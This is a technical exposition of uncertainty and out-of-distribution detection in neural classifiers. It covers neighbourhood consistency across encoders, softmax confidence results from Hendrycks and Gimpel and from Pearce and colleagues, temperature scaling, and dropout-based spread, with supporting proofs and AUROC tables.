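$$L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=L^{-\top}L'^{\top}f'(x).$$

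Even if two models agree on every probability, their representations may still be rotated and stretched relative to each other. The last step also requires an invertible $L$, which takes at least $d+1$ possible outputs. A language model with tens of thousands of possible words can satisfy this. A classifier with ten classes and 768-dimensional representations can't, so two such classifiers may agree on every probability while their representations differ by more than a linear map. In Park and colleagues' experiments with separately trained encoders, raw variance was indeed a poor and often misleading guide to reliability.

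### Neighbourhood consistency

Rotating a space doesn't change the distances inside it, so if an encoder represents a fox close to a certain dog, the two stay close after the rotation. Park and colleagues therefore describe an input by its position relative to a set of reference examples that every encoder can also represent, such as a sample of the training data. They keep only the $k$ nearest examples. A full list of distances would contain more detail than the comparison needs, and keeping the examples within a fixed radius would require choosing a suitable radius for each space.

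Let $N_i$ be the set of the $k$ reference examples nearest to the input in the space of encoder $i$. Neighbourhood consistency compares these sets for every pair of encoders:

$$\mathrm{NC}_k(x)=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|N_i\cap N_j|}{|N_i\cup N_j|}$$

The fraction is the Jaccard overlap, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If one encoder gives the neighbours {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and another gives {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, the sets share three of seven examples, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Park and colleagues use 5,000 reference examples and $k=100$. Two random sets of 100 neighbours would share two examples on average, for an overlap of about 0.01, so even a modest overlap is far above chance.

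The sum has $M(M-1)/2$ terms, but the formula divides it by $M^2$, so the maximum score is $(M-1)/(2M)$, not 1. This is 0.25 for two encoders and 0.45 for ten, and the two encoders with an overlap of 3/7 have a score of only 0.11. The division doesn't affect the ranking of inputs as long as $M$ stays fixed. For comparing ensembles of different sizes, it is better to divide by the number of pairs.

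Park and colleagues mention the overlap coefficient, the number of shared examples divided by $k$, as an alternative to the Jaccard overlap, and say that both rank inputs in the same order. This is true for two encoders but not always for three. For example, let $k=5$. If two encoders agree completely on one input and the third shares nothing with them, the average Jaccard overlap and the average overlap coefficient are both 0.33. If every pair of encoders shares two examples on a second input, the averages are 0.25 and 0.40. The first input therefore ranks higher than the second by Jaccard overlap but lower by overlap coefficient.

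Rotating the representations doesn't change an input's neighbour set, but some other linear maps do. Suppose an input lies at (0, 0) and has two reference examples, one at (1, 0) and a more distant one at (0, 2). If a second encoder stretches the first coordinate by 3, the example at (1, 0) moves to (3, 0) and the one at (0, 2) becomes the nearest. With $k=1$ the overlap is 0, although a head that divides the first coordinate by 3 would make exactly the same predictions as before. The construction behind Theorem 1 therefore also works against neighbourhood consistency when the encoders differ by an uneven stretch. Neighbourhood consistency solves the problem of rotated coordinates, but only reduces the more general problem of arbitrary coordinates.

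### A neighbour shared by all encoders

Theorem 2 gives the reason for looking at neighbours at all. Suppose a reference example $x^r$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input $x^*$ in every encoder's space. Suppose also that each head is Lipschitz continuous with a constant of at most $L$, which means that moving a representation by some distance moves the output by at most $L$ times that distance. Write $\sigma_r^2$ for the variance of the heads' predictions on the reference example. Then the variance of their predictions on the input satisfies

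$$\mathrm{Var}\big(g_i(h_i(x^*))\big)\le\left(\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon+\sigma_r\right)^2 .$$

The proof compares two encoders by way of the reference example. Within encoder $i$'s space, the prediction changes by at most $L\epsilon$ between the input and the example. The predictions of encoders $i$ and $j$ on the example differ by an amount that $\sigma_r$ controls on average. Moving back from the example to the input in encoder $j$'s space again costs at most $L\epsilon$. At no point does the proof subtract a vector in one space from a vector in another, so it makes no difference how the spaces are turned. (A slightly sharper argument removes the $\sqrt{2}$: standard deviations obey a triangle inequality, and the shifts from example to input have a standard deviation of at most $L\epsilon$.)

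How tight the bound is depends on the head. For a linear layer, $L$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and for several layers the factors multiply. With $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma_r=0.05$, the variance is at most 0.037. With $L=10$ the bound rises to 2.14, which is uninformative because a probability between 0 and 1 can never have a variance above 0.25. Some training methods hold $L$ at 1, but an ordinary head has no such limit, and a confident one tends to have large weights.

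The theorem also requires a reliable reference example, and nobody can tell which examples are reliable before knowing the tasks. Park and colleagues count shared neighbours instead, reasoning that an input with more of them is more likely to have a reliable one. A small $k$ admits only close examples but may include no reliable one, while a large $k$ probably includes a reliable example that is too far away to tighten the bound.

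This step from the theorem to the score is a heuristic, and the $k$ nearest neighbours of an input may not be close to it. A picture of an aeroplane given to encoders trained on cats and dogs still has 100 nearest reference pictures. They could be the same 100 in every representation space, which would produce a perfect score with a very large $\epsilon$. Adding the distance to those neighbours as a second score would catch this case if the aeroplane does lie far from them.

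Theorem 2 limits disagreement between the heads, but they can agree and still be wrong. If every encoder places a wolf among the same huskies, the neighbours match and all the heads wrongly predict "husky". Park and colleagues' definition of reliability allows several measures of performance, including the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, but the theorem covers only variance. Park and colleagues concede that a rigorous link between uncertainty and accuracy may be hard to establish, and they rely on experiments that find the two correlated.

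### An input without a shared neighbour

Theorem 3 concerns the converse case, an input with no consistent neighbour. Park and colleagues assume that every reference example is reliable, meaning that any two encoders' predictions on it differ by at most $\sigma$. They also assume that the heads are bi-Lipschitz, so each head stretches distances by at most a factor $L$ and shrinks them to no less than a fraction $m > 0$ of their original size. Under these assumptions, an input with no consistent neighbour is either far from the reference examples in every space or unreliable, meaning that at least two encoders' predictions on it differ by more than $\sigma$.

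They prove it by starting from an input with neither problem. Some encoder then places a reference example within $\epsilon$ of the input, and the predictions of all encoders on the input agree to within $\sigma$. In any other encoder's space, the predictions for the input and the example can differ by at most $L\epsilon+2\sigma$. Since the head shrinks distances by no more than the factor $m$, the two representations must lie within

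$$\epsilon'=\frac{L\epsilon+2\sigma}{m}$$

of each other. The reference example is thus a neighbour in every space, though by a looser standard. With $L=2$, $m=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.02$, the radius grows from 0.05 to 0.28. The stretched encoder shows why the looser radius is necessary, since uneven stretching moves an example away from the input without affecting any prediction.

The assumption that the head can shrink distances only by a limited factor is severe. Park and colleagues give linear heads as an example of bi-Lipschitz functions, but a linear head qualifies only if it never sends two different representations to the same output. A linear head that turns 768 numbers into ten logits always does this to some representations, so it doesn't qualify. Without the assumption, the conclusion can fail. Suppose each head uses only the first coordinate, and two encoders both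 place reference example P at (1, 0) and reference example Q at (1, 5). If one encoder places the input at (1, 0) and the other places it at (1, 5), the input coincides with P in one space and with Q in the other. It has no consistent neighbour, yet it is familiar in both spaces and both heads make the same prediction. For ordinary classifiers, low neighbourhood consistency is therefore a reason for suspicion, but the proof doesn't apply to them. Theorem 2 doesn't have this problem, because it needs only the upper limit $L$.

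### Several versions of one network

Raw spread needs no alignment when all the representations feed into the same head. This is the case for altered copies of an input, for dropout passes with dropout only in the encoder, and for copies of one encoder with a little noise in the weights. If the shared head has Lipschitz constant $L$, every distance between two outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between the two representations. Squaring and averaging gives

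$$\mathrm{Var}\big(g(h_i(x))\big)\le L^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(h_i(x)\big).$$

Low spread therefore guarantees similar outputs, which it could not do for separately trained encoders. High spread does not guarantee different outputs, because the vectors may differ in directions that don't affect the head's output. The inequality also requires Euclidean distance, since vectors with zero cosine spread can still differ in length and so produce different logits. Euclidean spread has the better mathematical guarantee, but vector length distorts it when a user compares familiar with unfamiliar inputs.

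Nguyen and colleagues give another reason to expect comparable coordinates with dropout. Dropout approximates a distribution over possible networks, but its samples tend to stay near one good solution and so are similar to each other, whereas separately trained networks may have settled on entirely different solutions. Dropout's narrow coverage is usually considered a defect because it leaves out other plausible networks, but here it makes the distances meaningful.

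Park and colleagues extend neighbourhood consistency to a single encoder by perturbing its weights. They keep the original weights $\theta^*$ and make $M-1$ noisy copies,

$$\theta_i=\theta^*+\Delta\theta_i, \qquad \Delta\theta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,s^2I),$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the noise and every weight receives an independent random change. They then compute $\mathrm{NC}_k$ across the original and the copies. This needs no further training, although each reference example has to go through every copy.

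Theorem 4 gives the same bound as Theorem 2 for the perturbed encoders, with a weaker condition on closeness. Theorem 2 requires the input and the reference example to lie within $\epsilon$ of each other in every copy, while Theorem 4 only requires the average of the fourth power of their distance to stay below $\epsilon^4$. $L$ becomes a similar average over the heads. If the distance is 0.05 in nine copies and 0.3 in the tenth, Theorem 2 needs an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 and Theorem 4 needs only 0.17. Theorem 4 pairs each copy with the best head for that copy, which nobody would train in practice. But its proof doesn't use the fact that the heads are the best ones, so the bound also holds for the single head that a user already has.

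The score is useful only at a suitable noise strength. With very weak noise, all copies have the same neighbours and every input gets the maximum score. With very strong noise, the neighbours are effectively random and every score is close to zero. Park and colleagues try 21 strengths from 0.00001 to 1 and keep the one at which the scores vary most across the pre-training data. This requires no labels and picks the strength that best separates sensitive inputs from insensitive ones. Their motivation is the idea that a network whose outputs tolerate small changes in its weights is more likely to generalise well. That idea concerns whole networks, and Theorem 4 doesn't extend it to single inputs. Only experiments can show how often a classifier's mistakes fall on the inputs whose neighbours change under noise.

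## Experiments on softmax confidence with unfamiliar inputs

Since 2016, researchers have measured the confidence that classifiers assign to inputs their training did not cover, such as images of clothing or noise. Softmax confidence does better in these tests than the proofs might suggest.

### The 2016 baseline

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained ordinary classifiers for pictures, text and speech and recorded the largest softmax output for each test input. They measured how well this number alone separated correct answers from wrong ones, and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which came from other datasets or a random number generator.

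| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Their mean softmax confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.62 | 0.95 |
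| Parts of speech in newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Read as a probability, the result for noise is absurd, since the classifier is 91% sure which digit it has been given. But real digits usually got even higher values, so a random noise image ranked below a random digit in 90% of pairs. A badly calibrated score can therefore still be a useful one. (The digit classifier used GELU units, so high confidence on noise isn't peculiar to the ReLU networks of the scaling theorem.)

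The AUROC for failure detection was 0.97 on MNIST (where the classifiers got 1.7% of the test images wrong), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (5% wrong) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (21% wrong).

The weakest result in the table comes from text that is close to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also got weak results in a second speech experiment, where they mixed recordings with background noise from sources such as restaurants and cars, and AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. They attribute this to the noise having little effect on the classifier, whose error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%. An extra module, trained on the network's internal representations to recognise artificially distorted speech, averaged 0.97, compared with 0.80 for softmax confidence. The module is clearly better at detecting a changed input. But for a user who only wants to catch mistakes, the small change in softmax confidence was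 appropriate, because the noise caused few additional mistakes.

In a 2021 survey of later results, Pearce and colleagues found that softmax scores reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 across datasets and architectures, and that methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically added 0.01 to 0.05. Gains of that size can matter more than they appear to. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, the density score of Mukhoti and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.930 to 0.979, which reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 7% to about 2%. The survey's results repeatedly use the same few sets of small images, so they aren't independent of each other.

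### Where an unfamiliar input has to land

Pearce and colleagues ask why softmax confidence works at all on unfamiliar inputs, given that the formula doesn't measure unfamiliarity. They first work out which representations the score can flag. Suppose a user flags any input that appears more uncertain than 95% of the training data. With two classes, the flagged inputs lie in a strip along the decision boundary, the flat surface where both logits are equal. If 95% of training inputs have a gap of more than 3 between their logits, which means a softmax confidence above 0.95, then an unfamiliar input is flagged only if its gap is below 3.

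The low-confidence strip extends outwards without limit, so an input can lie very far from all the training data and still get a low confidence. An input beyond one of the training clusters, on the side away from the boundary, has a larger gap than the training data, so softmax confidence doesn't flag it. A density score flags both inputs because both lie outside the clusters.

### Evenly spaced classes

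According to Pearce and colleagues, two side effects of ordinary training push unfamiliar inputs towards the uncertain region. One is the arrangement of the classes. Each row of the head's weight matrix $W$ is a direction in representation space, and an input's logit for a class is high when its representation points that way. Standard training penalises low probabilities for the correct class. Pearce and colleagues prove that, with a penalty on large weights and equally common classes whose average representations have equal length, the best arrangement has rows of equal length with

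$$\cos\theta_{ij} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

between every two of them. This is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement, though with many classes the rows for related ones, such as breeds of dog, leaned towards each other.

Even spacing enlarges the region where the score flags unfamiliar inputs. It also makes confidence fall when a representation turns away from its nearest class, which doesn't always happen otherwise. Suppose three classes have unit vectors pointing up, left and right. A unit-length representation that points right has a softmax confidence of 0.67. Turning it 26 degrees downwards raises its confidence to 0.70, because it moves away from "up" faster than from "right". If the three class vectors are 120 degrees apart, the same turn lowers the confidence from 0.69 to 0.64.

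To test whether the arrangement matters in practice, Pearce and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on three classes of MNIST digits. They froze the rows of $W$ in various arrangements, trained the rest of the network, and used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, as the unfamiliar data. Every arrangement gave an accuracy of around 99.5%, but only the evenly spaced rows and the rows left free to train gave a high AUROC. This is better evidence than a correlation between spacing and AUROC would be, because the experimenters set the spacing themselves. However, they tested only one small network, with three classes and three runs per arrangement. The result also means that a user can't tell from a classifier's accuracy whether its confidence is reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

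### Weak and unusual features

The other side effect concerns the encoder. Training rewards it for extracting whatever distinguishes the classes, and an unfamiliar picture probably contains few of those features, or contains them in odd combinations. Its representation then tends to be shorter than usual and to point between the class directions. Pearce and colleagues found both tendencies in networks trained on five picture datasets, and they combine them in a simplified formula. With evenly spaced rows of length one, and equal logits for all classes but the top one,

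$$\max_i p_i = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\!\left(-\|\phi(x)\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)\right)},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the representation and the nearest class direction. With ten classes, a representation of length 8 that points straight along a class direction has a confidence of 0.999. Halving its length lowers this to 0.90. If the cosine also falls from 1 to 0.5, the confidence is 0.56.

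Shorter vectors thus help softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs, while they mislead Euclidean spread, as Nguyen and colleagues found in their dropout experiments.

In a more exhaustive test, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had visible features of digits. Deeper networks also separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST better than shallow ones, even where the extra layers hardly improved accuracy.

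This explanation casts doubt on illustrations with two-dimensional data, such as the crescents of Ulmer and Cinà. A network with only two inputs has almost no features to extract, and the obvious way to move away from the training data in a plane is to go outwards, which amounts to the unlimited scaling that images don't allow.

### How much each cause of failure contributes

Pearce and colleagues also estimated why softmax scores fall short of a perfect AUROC. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. On every network they compared three scores:

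- The softmax entropy.
- The entropy after dividing the logits by ten, which separates inputs whose softmax outputs had all rounded to exactly 1. They attribute any improvement to rounding.
- The density of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training representations. They attribute its further improvement to two causes together: unfamiliar inputs that land beyond the training clusters (extrapolation), and ambiguous training inputs that have low confidence themselves.

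They attribute the remaining gap to a perfect score to overlap, where unfamiliar inputs fall inside the training clusters. Rounding did not lower these networks' scores.

| Trained on | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
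| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

(The paper prints 0.7% for the overlap on CIFAR-10, apparently a misprint for 10.7%, which is what the density score leaves over and what the mean requires.)

On average, overlap is a bigger problem than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, but this varies by dataset. Overlap is the smaller problem for the two simplest datasets and by far the larger one for CIFAR-100. If this pattern continues, overlap will be the main problem for classifiers with many similar classes, which is the opposite of the concern raised by the scaling theorem.

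The estimate for overlap is a remainder, so it also includes any error in the fitted Gaussians. A better density estimate might recover some of the loss. But Pearce and colleagues tuned the Gaussians to give the best AUROC, which a user without examples of the unfamiliar data couldn't do. These problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, and their net effect is unclear.

If two inputs have the same final representation, no score computed from it can tell them apart, whether the score uses softmax outputs, density or distance. A different encoder might separate them. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet-B1 pre-trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned it on datasets of satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Softmax confidence reached a mean AUROC of 0.990, entropy 0.995 and density 1.000. Pre-training probably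 helped, but the test was also easier, since a bean leaf looks very different from a satellite image.

### Unfamiliar inputs inside a known class

Pearce and colleagues give a simple example of overlap. They trained a network on three classes of Fashion-MNIST, one of which was ankle boots, and then gave it MNIST digits. The network consistently placed the digits among the boots and assigned them high confidence. When they instead trained a network on three classes of digits and gave it clothing, it reliably mapped the clothing to the low-confidence region. A good result for one dataset against another is therefore weak evidence of what will happen with the roles reversed, or with different classes from the same dataset.

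Neither of the two side effects helps here because, as far as this network can detect, the digits have the features of a known class in a usual combination. Moving the decision boundary would help only if it also caused the network to reject real boots.

### Ambiguous inputs

To test ambiguous inputs, Mukhoti and colleagues used a generative network to produce pictures halfway between two digits, and gave each picture several conflicting labels. They mixed these pictures with ordinary MNIST digits, trained three different networks on the mixture, and used Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar data.

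Softmax entropy had an AUROC of around 0.84 for all three networks, and the entropies of clothing overlapped heavily with those of ambiguous digits. Pearce and colleagues got about 0.94 with only ordinary digits as the familiar data. On the mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits, an ensemble reached 0.977 and the density score reached 0.998. But the density score needed an encoder designed to keep different inputs apart. In the simplest of the three networks, it reached only 0.71, which was worse than the same network's softmax entropy.

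Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that softmax entropy can't estimate epistemic uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues consider that too strong, because 0.84 is well above guessing. They accept that entropy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, and that it varies more between separately trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. But they expect the networks' average entropy to rise on those inputs as well. Both positions fit the data, and the usefulness of entropy in practice depends on how many ambiguous inputs a user will have.

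Ordinary MNIST seems to contain few ambiguous digits. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) found a 6 in the training set for which their network assigned 0.495 to "6" and 0.491 to "5". But when they grouped about 59,000 correctly classified digits by their softmax outputs, all but two fell into the group for their own class. Pearce and colleagues suggest checking a classifier's accuracy, since high accuracy in training and testing implies little ambiguity.

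The harm from confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones also depends on what the score is used for. If a radiologist looks at every uncertain scan, similar scores for the two kinds do little harm, because both should go to the radiologist. They do more harm if the hospital uses the score to decide which scans to label for further training, because labelling more ambiguous scans would cost money without removing the ambiguity.

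### Calibration and temperature scaling

Hendrycks and Gimpel report that the mean confidence of wrong answers was 0.86 on MNIST and 0.80 on CIFAR-10, which they present as a sign that softmax outputs are misleading. These figures alone don't prove miscalibration, because a calibrated classifier can also have high confidence in its few wrong answers. The result for noise is better evidence, because noise has no right answer, so any high confidence is unjustified. Pearce and colleagues cite work from 2017 that found modern networks generally overconfident on familiar data.

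Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number called the temperature, can reduce this overconfidence. Users normally fit the temperature on familiar examples held out from training. The division has little effect on how inputs rank by uncertainty. When Pearce and colleagues divided the logits of their ResNet-18 networks by ten, the AUROC of the entropy stayed the same to three decimal places on every dataset. With more than two classes, the order of some inputs can change. For example, with three classes, an input whose top logit leads the others by 1 and 10 has a confidence of 0.73, and one whose top logit leads both others by 1.8 has a confidence of 0.75. After division by ten, the first has a confidence of 0.44 and the second 0.37.

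The temperature fitted to familiar examples may not suit other inputs. If a digit classifier gives a noise image a confidence of 0.91 and the other nine logits are equal, a temperature of 1.5 lowers that confidence only to 0.69. Lowering it to 0.2 requires a temperature of about 5.6, which would also reduce the confidence for a clear digit from 0.999 to 0.36, although the classifier is nearly always right about clear digits. The same problem arises with milder shifts, such as darker photographs, if accuracy falls faster than the gaps between the logits shrink.

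Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee that a network can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ambiguous digits, and the networks' confidence differed from their accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. But the entropy of their predictions separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of only 0.84.

### Inputs designed to get high confidence

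In all these tests, the unfamiliar inputs were chosen without regard to the classifier's response. Other experimenters have searched for inputs that get high confidence. Pearce and colleagues list three kinds from work published between 2014 and 2018: pictures with small calculated changes, patterns produced by an evolutionary search, and computer-generated objects in unusual poses. All three can lead a classifier to make confident predictions that are wrong or meaningless.

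This is compatible with the good results on ordinary unfamiliar data, because a directed search can find exceptions that random sampling would almost never hit. The random 9 × 9 patterns covered a tiny fraction of the $2^{81}$ possible ones. If the search raises confidence above that of typical familiar inputs, the AUROC falls below 0.5 and the score becomes worse than guessing. So an AUROC from a standard test is a poor guide when someone has a motive to deceive the classifier, for example in a filter for banned images. Hendrycks and Gimpel left deliberately deceptive inputs to separate work, and Pearce and colleagues exclude them from their conclusions.

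### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests use larger pictures, more classes and unfamiliar data that more closely resemble the familiar data. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.917 on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, and 0.872 on pictures of textures. On two datasets chosen to resemble ImageNet, the AUROC fell to 0.821 and 0.732. The mean over all five unfamiliar datasets was 0.846, well within the range that Pearce and colleagues found in 2021.

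Large pre-trained encoders do somewhat better. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, has no fixed list of classes. A score called MCM compares the picture's representation with those of the class names, applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the maximum. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), MCM averaged 0.908 over four unfamiliar datasets, with ImageNet as the familiar one. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.922 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without labels. MCM was better on one dataset of scene photographs (0.926 against 0.882), while distance was better on textures (0.927 against 0.861). The two methods use different encoders and different scores, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the results.

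Many unfamiliar pictures can go undetected even when the average AUROC is 0.9. Li and colleagues set thresholds that accept 95% of ImageNet pictures and counted how many unfamiliar pictures also passed. With ConvNeXt V2-L, a recent convolutional network, 66% to 79% of the pictures in the ImageNet-OOD dataset passed, depending on the logit-based score. With a large DINOv2 model, 45% to 56% passed.

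Classifiers for a single kind of picture vary the most. In one experiment in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), softmax confidence was nearly perfect for one dataset and close to guessing for another:

| Trained on | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Colon images | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Satellite images | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Fashion | 0.924 | 0.987 |
| Food | 0.794 | 0.864 |
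| Garbage | 0.784 | 0.927 |
| Rocks | 0.563 | 0.783 |

The advantage of distance over softmax confidence grows from 0.016 for colon images to 0.22 for rocks, so the representations must still contain at least some of the information that softmax confidence misses. The result for rocks is imprecise, with a reported variation of about 0.10 around the mean, but a user who knew only the results for colon and satellite images would have had no reason to expect such a large advantage.

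## Experiments on spread within a single network

Getting several representations of an input takes the least compute when they all come from one network. Experimenters have done this by running the network repeatedly with dropout, giving it altered copies of the input, and training it to output a distribution instead of a single vector.

### Dropout and face photographs

In *SER-FIQ* (2020), Terhörst and co-authors used dropout to judge whether a photograph of a face is good enough to work with. They passed each photograph through a network several times with dropout switched on and measured the Euclidean distance between every two of the resulting representations. Nguyen and colleagues describe the quality score as a sigmoid of the negative average distance $\bar d$:

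$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\bar d)}$$

The score is 0.5 when all the representations coincide, and it falls towards 0 as they spread out.

Nguyen and colleagues object that the quality of a photograph concerns aleatoric uncertainty, whereas dropout varies the network and so measures epistemic uncertainty. This distinction may matter little in practice, because a badly blurred face is also unlike most training photographs. Their objection to Euclidean distance is more serious, because the wrong distance measure can reverse the ranking.

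### Unfamiliar pictures with a smaller spread

Nguyen and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits with dropout before every layer. They compared the spread of the last layer's vectors, the logits, for digits with the spread for printed letters from the notMNIST dataset.

| Training | Test accuracy | Distance | Larger spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 98.85% | Euclidean | Digits |
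| 100 epochs | 98.82% | Euclidean | Letters, with much overlap |
| 100 epochs, spectral normalisation | 99.27% | Euclidean | Digits |
| 10 epochs | 98.85% | Cosine | Letters, with less overlap |

After 10 epochs (runs through the training data), the network's accuracy had stopped improving, but the unfamiliar letters had a smaller spread than the digits, measured by Euclidean distance. The letters would therefore have counted as better inputs under the score of Terhörst and co-authors. Training ten times longer mostly restored the expected order without improving accuracy, so accuracy does not show whether the order is right. Spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances, kept the behaviour stable during long training but left the order reversed.

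The arithmetic of dropout suggests why. Suppose a linear layer receives activations $x_i$ and each stays switched on with probability $r$. The variance of output $y_j$ across passes is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_j) = r(1-r)\sum_i (W_{ij}x_i)^2 .$$

Halving every activation divides this variance by four but, apart from the effect of the layer's constants, doesn't change the angles between the outputs. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar pictures activate the units only weakly. If so, the outputs for those pictures will have a small Euclidean spread.

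The measurements fit this explanation. Euclidean spread rose with the average length of the vectors, and the relationship was almost the same for digits and letters, so Euclidean spread added little information beyond vector length. With cosine distance, the relationship differed between digits and letters. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in a network that learned to reconstruct digits without labels.

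### Adding spread to softmax scores

To test whether spread helps to detect unfamiliar inputs, Nguyen and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Run the input through the network 32 times, switching off a random 10% of the units each time.
2. At each layer, compute the cosine distance between all 496 pairs of vectors and keep the largest.
3. Compute three scores from the 32 softmax outputs: the largest entry and the entropy of the average output, and the mutual information.
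4. Give all these numbers to a detector that has learned from examples to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

The detector was either a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the numbers, or a random forest of 500 decision trees. Nguyen and colleagues compared each detector with one that received only the three softmax-based scores. They repeated every experiment 100 times with different training examples. These are the results when the detector was trained on 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar examples. The rows for digits and languages are averages over six combinations of training and test data.

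| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Detector | AUROC, softmax scores | AUROC, spread added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits; other small pictures | Logistic regression | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| | Random forest | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Six languages; other languages | Logistic regression | 0.886 | 0.925 |
| | Random forest | 0.849 | 0.927 |
| Program files; new malware families | Logistic regression | 0.789 | 0.793 |
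| | Random forest | 0.757 | 0.791 |
| Program files; Brazilian malware | Logistic regression | 0.685 | 0.741 |
| | Random forest | 0.724 | 0.839 |

In the image experiment, the detector learned from one of three unfamiliar datasets and had to recognise the other two. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, notMNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. Even with ten examples of each kind, adding spread raised the random forest's average AUROC from 0.942 to 0.967. With 1,000 examples of each kind, Euclidean spread raised the random forest's AUROC by only 0.004, compared with 0.023 for cosine spread, and it lowered the logistic regression's AUROC in five of the six combinations.

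Training the digit network with spectral normalisation reduced the benefit of spread. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the logistic regression then reached an average AUROC of 0.985 from the softmax-based scores alone and 0.986 with spread, compared with 0.967 and 0.980 on the ordinary network. So spread partly makes up for a weakness that a change in training can also remove, if retraining is possible.

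In the language experiment, the network learned to classify 200-character passages as French, Spanish, German, English, Italian or Portuguese. The unfamiliar languages were Basque, Polish, Luganda, Finnish, Tongan and Xhosa. The detector learned from one of these and had to detect the other five. The largest gain came with 100 Tongan passages, which raised the random forest's AUROC from 0.765 to 0.915. However, results with Tongan were unstable. With ten passages, the logistic regression improved from 0.791 to 0.880, but the standard deviations across repeated runs were 0.244 and 0.125. Nguyen and colleagues describe the standard deviations as much smaller than the effects, but in this comparison both were larger than the gain of 0.089.

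They also compared Basque with Catalan. The classifier had learned neither language, but Catalan resembles French and Italian. Spread was somewhat higher for Basque, while mutual information hardly distinguished the two. A measure of unfamiliarity should be higher for Basque, but the evidence is a pair of histograms in which the languages overlap heavily.

The malware classifier, MalConv, reads the raw bytes of a program and had dropout only before its final, fully connected layers. One set of unfamiliar files was 363 programs from malware families absent from the training data. The other came from a Brazilian financial institution and contained only malware that the scanning service VirusTotal had first seen before 2012. On the new families, the logistic regression gained almost nothing from the extra inputs when it had 100 examples of each kind, and with 25 its AUROC fell from 0.778 to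 0.766. Extra inputs give a detector more weights to fit, which can make it less accurate when examples are scarce. The random forest improved in every malware setting, and on the Brazilian files with 100 examples of each kind it also caught more of the unfamiliar files (80% instead of 69%). Nguyen and colleagues infer that the relation between spread and unfamiliarity isn't linear.

The detector may have scored well on malware partly by separating malicious files from harmless ones. All the unfamiliar files were malicious, while the familiar files may have included harmless programs, as the test set of a malware classifier normally does.

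### Detectors without unfamiliar examples

All these detectors learned from some unfamiliar inputs, which a user may not have. In their appendix, Nguyen and colleagues tried two kinds of detector that learn only from familiar digits. An isolation forest flags inputs that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the familiar data.

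| Unfamiliar data | Isolation forest, softmax scores | Isolation forest, spread added | Support vector machine, softmax scores | Support vector machine, spread added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 0.876 | 0.858 | 0.556 | 0.191 |
| Printed letters | 0.842 | 0.869 | 0.533 | 0.307 |
| Clothing | 0.861 | 0.883 | 0.526 | 0.212 |

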